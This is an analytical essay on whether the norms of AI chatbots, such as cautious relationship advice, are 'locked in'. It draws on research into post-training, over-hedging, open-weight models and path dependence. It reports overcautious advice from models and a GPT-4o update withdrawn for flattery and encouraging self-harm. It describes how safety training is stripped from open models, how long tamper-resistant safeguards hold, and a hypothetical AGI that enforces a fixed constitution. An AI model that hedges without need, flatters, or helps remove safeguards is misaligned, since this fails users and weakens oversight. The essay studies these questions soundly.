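# Two meanings of lock-in for AI norms: no alternative can be built, or most people keep the default

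## The dispute over whether AI norms are locked in

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Each model follows norms, or standards of conduct, that govern what it refuses, how it hedges and which advice it gives. The company that trains the model, its vendor, first sets these norms, which then reach the model's users. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

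Some critics say that the vendors' norms are becoming "locked in". William MacAskill and Lukas Finnveden, who write about the very long-term future, use that term for values or institutions that last for an extremely long time. Critics of present-day models use it more loosely. They may mean that nobody can build a model with other norms, or that such models exist but most people stay with the vendor's. People can argue about lock-in without saying which of these they mean.

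### How a vendor gives a model its norms

Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining as the stage of training in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, producing a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, recalls that earlier models could express a wide range of opinions and that people could easily get them to repeat the toxic ones.

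In post-training, the vendor narrows this range by giving the model example replies to imitate and rewarding some of its replies over others. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse some requests and follow the vendor's standards of conduct. It overlaps with training for helpfulness and tone, so an outsider can seldom tell which kind of training produced a given behavior.

Much of the rewarding relies on graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The criterion may be quality, helpfulness or even justice, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Developers use many such picks to estimate statistically what graders prefer, then train the model to produce replies that fit the estimate. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that graders sometimes apply the designers'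 preferences rather than their own to new cases that the designers have no time to judge. Some picks may reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent graders from their data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

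Software can also do the grading. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) trained advice-giving models on scores from another language model. They had first checked that model's rankings, which matched those of a human majority on roughly 72% of pairs.

### One norm, from the grader to the screen

OpenAI has published a norm for how ChatGPT should respond to questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" According to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" and should instead ask questions and help the person weigh pros and cons.

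Suppose a grader at some vendor reads two replies to the woman's message. One tells her to go. The other tells her that her feelings make sense and suggests an open conversation, perhaps a counsellor. The grader picks the gentler one, maybe because the instructions favour it or because it is nicer to read. Kumar and colleagues note as a weakness that people judge advice by what it does for them over time, but vendors collect feedback at the moment of reading. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more probable. After enough such picks, the gentle reply becomes the model's default, the one people get if they don't ask for anything else.

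A deployer, meaning a business or developer that builds a product on the vendor's model, may stand between the vendor and the woman. A dating company with an advice feature is one example. The deployer can write standing instructions that call for blunter advice, and vendors expect some deployers to do this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults that they can. The company's rulebook for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges that the defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". On any ordinary reading, advice about a boyfriend falls under the defaults. However, *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that particular decisions of a model can resist a deployer's legitimate instructions, even where further training would easily break its safety behaviour. If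 the deployer writes no instructions, the user gets the vendor's default unless she asks for something else.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive, widely used models (from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) with advice from people. The study used 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where readers vote comments up or down. Each model received only the text of a post, without instructions, and van Nuenen compared its reply with the highest-voted substantial comment.

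He measured style by counting words and phrases from fixed lists. His "leave ratio", for example, divides the number of expressions such as "break up" and "walk away" by the total number of those and expressions such as "communicate" and "forgive". It was 0.58 for the Reddit comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. The models also hedged more and used therapeutic vocabulary at 2 to 4.5 times the human rate. In the human comments, phrases that authorise an action ("you can leave") outnumbered phrases that affirm or console by five to one, while in the models' replies the ratio was about one to four. Word counts don't distinguish advice to leave from a mere mention of leaving, but two people read 50 matched pairs and, in all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference, agreed on which reply leaned more towards leaving.

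Van Nuenen offers evidence against the explanation that the models hedge because the posts are unclear. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the qualifying human comments used the language of leaving. The top comments on these posts had a leave ratio of 0.87, while the models' replies ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. The gap was widest here, where the commenters agreed most, but partly because he selected these posts for having human comments full of leave-words. A second test avoids this problem and shows that the models' replies stayed cautious even on posts the models themselves classified as harmful. On the 891 posts that all four models placed in a harmful category, the forum's leave ratio was 0.64 and the models' was 0.39, a gap only slightly smaller than the one across the whole sample.

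The study is easy to over-read in two ways. Van Nuenen says safety training may encourage validation, hedging and harm-avoidance, but he measured only the first two. A low rate of advice to leave is at most an indirect sign of harm-avoidance. His benchmark is also extreme because, as he notes, voting on this forum rewards blunt certainty. He therefore measured the distance from one unusually decisive crowd, and we can infer little from it about the advice a friend would give.

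In the abstract, he calls safety training "one plausible contributor" to the models' caution, alongside the averaging of training data and the general design of assistants. In the discussion, he calls it the most plausible explanation, but grants that the study's design cannot rule out the others. One experiment narrows the possibilities slightly. When he told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in advice to leave by 38%, though the replies became even more consoling. The models could produce a good part of the blunter style but did not do so unprompted, which suggests that the caution is a default. The experiment does not show which stage of training produced it.

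Kumar and colleagues come closer to answering that. They found the same tendency in three much stronger models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, an automated judge classed 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies as supportive reassurance, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. They also tested Olmo-3-7B, a small model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. Reassurance made up 26.9% of the base model's replies. It rose to 70.2% after training on example replies and 78.2% after training on pairs of better and worse replies, then ended at 74.0%. Post-training therefore produced most of the tendency in this model, and the examples increased it far more than the pairs did. This doesn't prove that safety training in particular was responsible, because post-training teaches many things at once. The people who chose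 the examples may also matter more than the graders who pick between two replies, whom critics tend to blame.

### Open-weight and closed-weight models

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. With a closed-weight model such as Claude, the vendor keeps the weights private and people use the model through the vendor's service. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it.

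Norms are far less secure in open-weight models than in closed-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues explain that people can train an open-weight model further to undo its safety training, or delete code that blocks harmful uses, and that the vendor can never recall copies already released. The vendor of a closed-weight model can change the model's norms for everyone at once and watch for misuse.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a lag of only several months.

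### The exchange

The critic first charges that a few vendors, through the graders they hire and instruct, are fixing a narrow idea of safe behaviour for everyone else. Published work supports each part of this charge. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) complains that researchers hardly address whose values a model should have, while the big firms' approaches spread through the field. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that talk of safety hides a set of values, typically "static and monocultural", behind an assumed consensus about what is harmful. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism in medicine, where it considers overcautious answers dangerous in themselves.

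The critic can also cite *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compared 26 models on cultural questions. Base models refused almost nothing, and 15 of the 26 models refused the most sensitive questions more often than questions in the next tier of sensitivity. The two leading commercial models in the comparison did not show this pattern, so the critic should be wary of generalizing about all vendors.

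The objector argues that norms are not locked in if anyone can strip the safety training out of an open-weight model at small cost. Peter, who shares the critic's worry about corporate control, makes the same argument. Online communities irritated by refusals soon "un-aligned" open models, and the American company Perplexity did the same to DeepSeek's model shortly after its release. Peter sees this as a chance for governments, doctors' associations or local communities to give models norms of their own. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties group, also finds reasons to hope that language models will end up "less like tanks and more like muskets", within reach of many and not only of a few giant companies. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but has become dramatically more accessible and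 popular in recent months.

The critic replies that almost nobody uses the altered models. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Peter concedes that reaching a large audience takes costly infrastructure as well as a retrained model. "Almost nobody" may be too strong if the practice is spreading, as WBUR reports, but it could become popular among enthusiasts and still account for a tiny share of all use.

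The objector and the critic are arguing about different claims. The objector is attacking the impossibility claim, that nobody in a stated group can build a usable system that departs from the norm within a stated cost. The critic is defending the default claim, that usable alternatives exist but most use follows the norm set by the vendor's default, and would not have followed it if the default had been different.

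If a hobbyist retrains an open-weight model until it will say "leave him" to someone like the woman in the example, and the result works well in other respects, the impossibility claim is false for that norm and for people with the hobbyist's skills and budget. But the woman, who has never heard of the retrained model, still opens the app already on her phone and reads that her feelings are valid. The hobbyist's success doesn't show whether she, and most people like her, will keep getting the vendor's default. The critic's answer has a similar flaw, because even if nearly all users keep the default, that doesn't show that an alternative is impossible to build. The word "fixing" in the opening charge allowed both readings, and neither speaker asked which was meant.

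The critic's reply also doesn't fully support the default claim. Low use of altered models is evidence that most use stays with the default, but not that people would have ended up elsewhere under a different default. They may simply like the gentle reply. Kumar and colleagues have some evidence on this, but it is mixed. When experienced advice-givers ranked anonymous replies, they put the ordinary Olmo model above versions trained to imitate Reddit comments about three-quarters of the time, but those versions were often contemptuous rather than just challenging. The ordinary model had almost no advantage in immediate appeal over a better-made alternative that challenged people more without sneering at them. Raters expected the alternative to help more in the long term, but also saw more potential for harm in it. None of these raters had to look for the other reply, as a user who wants to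 escape a default must.

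## The claim that alternatives cannot be built

The impossibility claim is the easier of the two to refute, since a single working alternative is enough. It is also easy to state too loosely to test. A more precise version is that nobody in group G can, by date T and for less than cost C, build a system that departs from norm N and is usable for task U. "Can" also needs defining, because a person may lack the technique, the money or the legal permission.

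Enlarging the group, raising the budget or allowing more time can make a true claim of impossibility false but never a false one true, because whoever could build the alternative before still can. A stricter standard of "usable" has the opposite effect, as does counting illegality as an obstacle. Two people who both mean impossibility can therefore be making different claims. A critic who keeps raising the standard of "usable" will eventually be right that no alternative can be built, and an objector who keeps adding people to the group will eventually be right that one can.

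### How the blanks change the answer

If the group is only the woman who asked about her boyfriend, and she can't program, the claim that nobody in it can build a blunter adviser is true but uninteresting. The claim becomes false if the group also includes the hobbyist. A critic therefore has to name a group whose inability to build one would matter, such as everyone outside the company that trained the model.

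Cost matters most when a norm is deeply embedded in a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. If removing a norm meant repeating a training run of that size, a rich company or a government could afford to do it, unlike a hobbyist.

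Whether it is possible to build an alternative can also depend on which of a model's norms someone wants to change. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from recent experiments that developers can build a fairly durable safeguard by leaving a whole field of science out of the training data. Filtering the data for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, has no such lasting effect. So people with few resources might be unable to turn a certain model into an expert on dangerous biology but still be able to make it refuse less.

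For the legal sense, take a developer in Paris who was building a product on Fable 5, a closed-weight model from the American company Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the order was an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreigner could use either model. The developer's skills and budget had not changed, but the product was impossible to build until Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

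"Usable" may be the hardest term in the claim to pin down, because it depends on the task. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open-weight model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but for professional programming, the claim that outsiders had no usable open model to build on may have been roughly true in early 2025 and false by August 2026. For relationship advice, R1 was probably already good enough.

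### Could leave, but will not

Someone could accept all this and still think that impossibility is the wrong thing to argue about. MacAskill takes roughly that view of lock-in in general, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He counts cases where a ruling group shapes society to its taste indefinitely among the central ones that people have in mind when they speak of lock-in. The rulers in such cases could change their minds but won't, so a definition of lock-in as a state that a society can't escape leaves these cases out.

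MacAskill also considers calling a society locked in if its present state will very probably persist, but it is hard to decide what counts as persisting. A society that swings forever between boom and bust keeps changing, yet its range of futures is narrow. A society may also pass a moment that settles a great deal about later centuries without making anything permanent, for example when one country rather than another comes to dominate the world. He ends up preferring the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

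The best definition of lock-in he knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). On their account, a feature of the world is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do. If they were our own probabilities, we could lock in a feature of the future merely by learning something about it.

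Finnveden and colleagues choose this definition over one based on ability, such as Ord's in *The precipice* (2020), which treats lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. They object that an ability-based definition requires specifying who has which options, which is often hard, especially for beings created to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to arguments.

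The definition can also be applied to a norm, on a much shorter timescale. Suppose that in 2026 the imaginary observer gives the gentle norm a 40% chance of governing most relationship advice from AI in 2046, and divides the rest among several blunter norms. By 2030 the observer gives the gentle norm a 95% chance. A law may have made every blunter model unavailable, or blunter models may be free to download but hardly anyone downloads them. Uncertainty falls by the same amount in both cases, so the gentle norm is equally locked in. Showing that alternatives can be built therefore does not disprove lock-in in this sense.

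Outsiders' inability to build an alternative doesn't guarantee lock-in either. If they can't alter a closed-weight model but its vendor may revise the norm next month, the norm's future is still open. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and a closed-weight model's norms are somewhat similar. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. The norm changed even though none of the model's users could have retrained it.

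We shouldn't adopt the long-term writers' alarm along with their definitions. Finnveden and colleagues reserve "global value lock-in" for something that lasts at least millions of years, and MacAskill looks for effects about as persistent as extinction. A habit of hedging that lasts through several generations of chatbots falls far short of both standards. The motives also differ, because MacAskill's rulers want things to stay as they are and work to keep them that way, while a person who keeps a vendor's default may have no view about it.

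Ord describes another case that the word "impossible" tends to blur. He says humanity could lose its potential through an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He divides these dystopias by who wants them. In a desired dystopia, people mistakenly want the world they have. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for people to coordinate on a change.

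A small version could arise with AI norms. Suppose that every dating company and its customers would like its assistant to give blunter advice, but each company's lawyers treat the vendor's default as the normal standard of care. A company that departed from the default alone would take the blame if a customer came to harm. If all the companies departed together, the standard would change, but without a way to coordinate, they all keep the default. As defined here, the impossibility claim is false in this case, because any of the companies could build the blunter assistant at any time. The obstacle is coordinating its adoption, so the case belongs with the default claim, even though everyone involved would sincerely say "we can't change it".

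### Hard cases

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill explains how a power that dominates the world might use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to make its constitution last forever. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The rulers would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution. They would put it in charge of the military and police machines, or design those machines to obey it in disputes, and store copies of it in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the rulers would periodically reload the original to check that those systems still had the goals they started with. The machines would also watch for anyone trying to build military or police AI with different loyalties.

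Ordinary citizens would then be unable to build an alternative on almost any budget. Whether the rulers could build one depends on whether they kept a way to overrule the AGI. If they did, they could change course but would be unlikely to, which is the situation MacAskill worries about. If they didn't, even a group that included every human being couldn't build an alternative.

The AGI itself is hard to classify within the group. It presumably could set up a different constitution but doesn't want to. The simplest rule is to count someone as able if they would succeed if they tried, however unlikely they are to try. The AGI is then able, so an impossibility claim that covers it is false, even though nothing will ever change. This sort of being led Finnveden and colleagues to stop relying on ability, and it shows that refuting an impossibility claim can provide little reassurance.

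A claim that no alternative can be built may deserve attention even when it is true only until next year, if someone can use that year to prevent alternatives for longer. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A more ordinary hard case is a norm that every closed-weight model follows and no open-weight model does. Outsiders can't retrain the closed models, and if the norm is one of the vendor's hard rules, deployers can't override it either. In that case, outsiders can't build a system *on those models* that departs from the norm. But anyone who can run an open-weight model already has such a system, so the general claim that no alternative can be built is false. The critic can defend it only by saying that the open models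 aren't good enough for the task, and the argument then depends on how far behind they are.

Norms rooted in pretraining data are even harder to assess, because the phrase covers two different things. A model may not help with a subject because it never learned it. Such ignorance can be fairly durable and affects what people can build, but "norm" is an awkward word for it. A model may also have picked up a manner, such as hedging, from the way people write online. The evidence on filtering does little to support the critic's claim in this second case, since changes to the pretraining data seem to have no lasting effect on simple tendencies. The gentle norm in the running example does not seem to come from pretraining either, given how little of it Kumar and colleagues found in Olmo's base model.

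### If vendors stopped releasing open models

In 2026, the claim that no alternative can be built is false for many norms, because people can download capable models and modify them. Several developments could change that, most directly an end to open releases.

The supply of models that developers can download and modify is large but depends on few companies. Chinese laboratories are now the global default for such models, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The paper describes American releases as voluntary one-offs that developers can't plan around. The leading American laboratories don't open even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would train smaller models to imitate them. Mondaq reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where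 developers share models, are built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

A halt would leave people with the copies of open-weight models they already have. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* points out that not even a government can take these back. Casper and colleagues count more than three million downloads a month for one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025.

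The effect of a halt would therefore depend on the task. Someone who wants blunt relationship advice could use a 2026 model for a long time, but someone who wants a programming assistant with different norms would find the old models less and less adequate. For that person, the claim that alternatives cannot be built would slowly become true. This would happen only if every capable vendor stopped publishing weights, because people could keep building on good weights from even one laboratory.

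### How far open models lag

Open models could also keep being released but fall so far behind the best models that nobody wants to build on them. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

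Four months is a generous estimate of the lag because Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the test scores. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

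Governments have made their own estimates. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has compared specific Chinese models with American ones, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has measured the lag in hacking ability. The table lists their results alongside those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Measured by | Published | Subject | Lag of open-weight models |
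|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Mondaq | May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, as reported by Mondaq | July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
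| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last column does not establish that the gap is widening, because the tests differ, and so do the rules for deciding that one model has matched another. The comparisons that keep the method roughly constant show different trends. Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in earlier models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, reads Epoch's index as showing a gap of roughly three to seven months since R1. It adds that standardised tests give an incomplete picture, because they run coding models in a bare setup and not in the software that developers trained them to use.

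A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The leading vendors do not seem to be pulling so far ahead that others can never catch up. A vendor that is half a year ahead in May seems to be about half a year ahead in October, so the claim that no alternative can be built holds for each new capability only until others match it. Most norms of conduct hardly depend on the newest capability. A model doesn't need to lead the field to tell someone to leave a bad relationship, and people may not even need a data centre to run it, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. A gap of several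 years could make the claim true for demanding work, such as long programming projects, but it would still be false for relationship advice.

### Legal limits

Governments could make alternatives illegal, or cut off the weights people build them from. China has taken a step towards cutting off weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the country's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies in October 2026. The draft covers models that meet thresholds that include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The public can comment until 15 November, and the final rules will determine what needs a licence.

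The effect of the controls would depend on how officials combine and apply the thresholds. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the training threshold. A model could fall well below that threshold and still rank in the top ten. If meeting one criterion is enough, the ranking criterion would cover the models that keep the open-weight lag short. China's commerce ministry calls the controls limited and says most AI technologies would remain eligible for export.

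The draft's exemptions matter more here than its thresholds. Foreigners could still use the restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, which let other programs send requests to a vendor's service. But they could not retrain the models, like users of closed-weight models today. For people outside China, the rules could therefore make an open-weight model's successor closed-weight, even if nobody intended to protect the model's norms.

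In July 2026, the White House was leaning towards bans on specific Chinese open models rather than a blanket ban, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* describes an open letter from 25 companies, investors and foundations against premature restrictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, although the *Times* also reported that OpenAI was privately lobbying for restrictions on the Chinese models. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models did not cover open ones.

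Another kind of limit would restrict who may have the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel propose stricter release conditions for more capable models, and suggest that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A hospital might then be able to build an alternative that a hobbyist could not.

All these measures concern the supply or use of models. As reported, none would specifically forbid people to change the manner of a model they already have or its threshold for refusal. Such a ban is conceivable, but it would discourage people from building alternatives rather than make it impossible. A bank would obey the ban, so the claim that alternatives cannot be built would become true for banks. The claim would stay false for any group that includes people who might ignore the ban, such as anonymous enthusiasts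 with downloaded copies.

### Safeguards that resist modification

Developers might instead try to build open-weight models whose safety training lasts. Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how much further training it withstands, usually counted in steps. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights in response to a batch of examples.

According to Casper and colleagues, standard safety training and methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have consistently withstood only dozens of steps of further training. The best methods designed to resist tampering last several hundred steps when other researchers test them, though their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of that difference may come from the units, because one step can include many examples. But independent testers have also broken defences that looked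 strong in their inventors' tests, and the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Filtering the pretraining data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appear to resist more adversarial training than any earlier work had tried. The comparison covers work on hazardous biological knowledge, and the paper cautions that it is rough because models, data and batch sizes differ. Casper and colleagues say the most durable filtered models have withstood thousands of training steps, but they doubt that even this is a meaningful barrier. They also note that one attempt at filtering, in OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They think enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome.

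These safeguards raise the cost C. They could make the impossibility claim true for people below some budget, and a future method might raise that budget a great deal. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss the approach. It is also hard to know how well current models do, because Casper and colleagues could find published results of such tests from before release for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

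The durable results, though, are about a model's knowledge. Critics of AI norms mostly complain about a model's behavior, such as how readily it refuses, how much it hedges and whether it will tell someone to leave. Filtering has not produced lasting safeguards for these tendencies, and a developer who wanted to make the gentle norm permanent in an open-weight model would currently have no proven way to do it.

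## How early adoption entrenches an option that has rivals

The gentle adviser could end up with nearly all the users even if people are free to build a blunter one. Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on earlier events as well as on people's present preferences and costs. W. Brian Arthur (1983) illustrates this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* with an island where all the cars arrive at about the same time. The drivers start with no preference for either side of the road, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. At first they split at random. Then one side gets ahead, perhaps because of how a few drivers reacted to a dog in the road, and everyone else joins it. Paying one driver to change sides would then achieve nothing, even though the other side of the road is still available.

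The driving example depends on increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur modeled such choices and made the model famous with *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). That article has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

### Arthur's model

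Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out. They know what both technologies currently offer, choose the one that benefits them more, and keep it. The two types of adopter, R and S, are equally common and arrive in random order. R adopters naturally prefer A, and S adopters naturally prefer B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
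|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S adopter | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. The other terms are the technologies' values before anyone has adopted them, so aR is greater than bR and bS is greater than aS.

While neither technology is far ahead, each type follows its natural preference. An S adopter gives up B once A pays more:

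aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB

Write d for A's lead, nA − nB. Collecting the terms and dividing by s gives

d > (bS − aS)/s

The right-hand side is the strength of an S adopter's preference for B, divided by the value of one extra adopter. By the same reasoning, an R adopter gives up A once d < (bR − aR)/r. This threshold is negative, meaning B must be ahead.

Between these two limits, each arrival moves d up or down by one with equal chance, so d follows a random walk. Beyond either limit, both types choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. The limits are therefore "absorbing barriers", and the walk is certain to reach one of them eventually.

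In an example from the economic historian Douglas Puffert, R adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, S adopters value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. S adopters prefer B by 2 points, so they are indifferent when A leads by 20 adopters. Once A leads by 21, S adopters choose it too, and A wins permanently. B likewise wins permanently once it leads by 21.

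From an even start, the average number of adoptions before lock-in is the product of the distances to the two barriers, 21 × 21 = 441. This assumes that indifferent adopters stick with their natural preference. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* instead assumes that they choose at random, which lowers the average to about 414.

A's chance of winning from a given lead also follows from the coin-tossing. Because the tosses are fair, the average of the possible final leads must equal the present lead. If A is 10 ahead and its chance of winning is p, then 21p − 21(1 − p) = 10, so p is 31/42, or 74%. In general, A's chance from a lead of x is (x − nR)/(nS − nR), where nS is the barrier at which A wins and nR the one at which B wins. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* has nS − x on top for this case, which is B's chance.)

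| A's lead | A's chance of winning | What B needs to win the next S adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Nothing, since B is 2 points better for them |
| 10 | 74% | Nothing, since B is 1 point better for them |
| 21 | 100% | An improvement of more than 0.1 points |
| 200 | 100% | An improvement of more than 18 points |

The last column shows that B needs only a tiny improvement just after A crosses the barrier, but a much larger one later. At a lead of 200, a subsidy of 5 points for B would change nobody's choice. A subsidy of more than 22 points would win over both S and R adopters, but it would have to continue for about 180 adoptions before S adopters chose B without it. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both technologies in use is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies don't bring back the losing technology and large ones drive out the winning one.

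This kind of lock-in can happen while B remains available. Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, and nothing in the model withdraws B or makes it worse. An S adopter who arrives when A is 200 ahead can still choose B and get exactly what it offered before A gained its lead.

Every adopter in the model compares both options and picks the better one, so lock-in doesn't require anyone to be lazy or badly informed. This is one possible reason why most use might stay with an AI vendor's default. Everyone after the first 21 adopters would choose whichever norm the vendor had given those 21, whether gentle or blunt.

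### When a lead is not enough

That result depends on how much each adopter adds. If the figure is 0.001 instead of 0.1, A must lead by 2,001 adopters to win, and lock-in takes about four million adoptions on average. Returns may also stop growing. If each adopter adds 0.1 points but a technology gains nothing after its fifteenth, popularity can add at most 1.5 points. That is less than the 2 points by which each type prefers its own favourite, so the two technologies share the market indefinitely. Arthur allows for this outcome when the benefits of experience run out. Some technologies even become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites are taken. The technology with fewer adopters then gains more, and the market ends up evenly split.

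Preferences can also matter more than luck. If 55% of adopters are R and 45% are S, A's chance of winning from an even start rises from 50% to about 98.5%. Even if B starts 10 ahead, A still wins about 89% of the time. A vendor's default could therefore give B a lead of that size and B would still usually lose, although a lead of 21 would always make B win. So we can't tell from nearly everyone's use of the gentle norm whether it won because of an early lead or because a modest majority preferred gentleness.

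The winner may also be worse for everyone. Puffert describes a variation in which all adopters value A at 10 and B at 4, but each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A better for the next, and nobody ever chooses B. Yet if 90 people had all adopted B, it would be worth 31, compared with 19 for A after as many adoptions. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that B's owner could prevent this outcome by selling below cost at first and raising the price later. This objection applies to some extent to AI, where vendors promote their own products and can afford early losses. It is weaker if nobody can yet tell that B will become better. It is also weaker for norms, which are harder to own than products. If a vendor spent money making blunt advice popular, its rivals could offer the same advice the next month.

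### QWERTY

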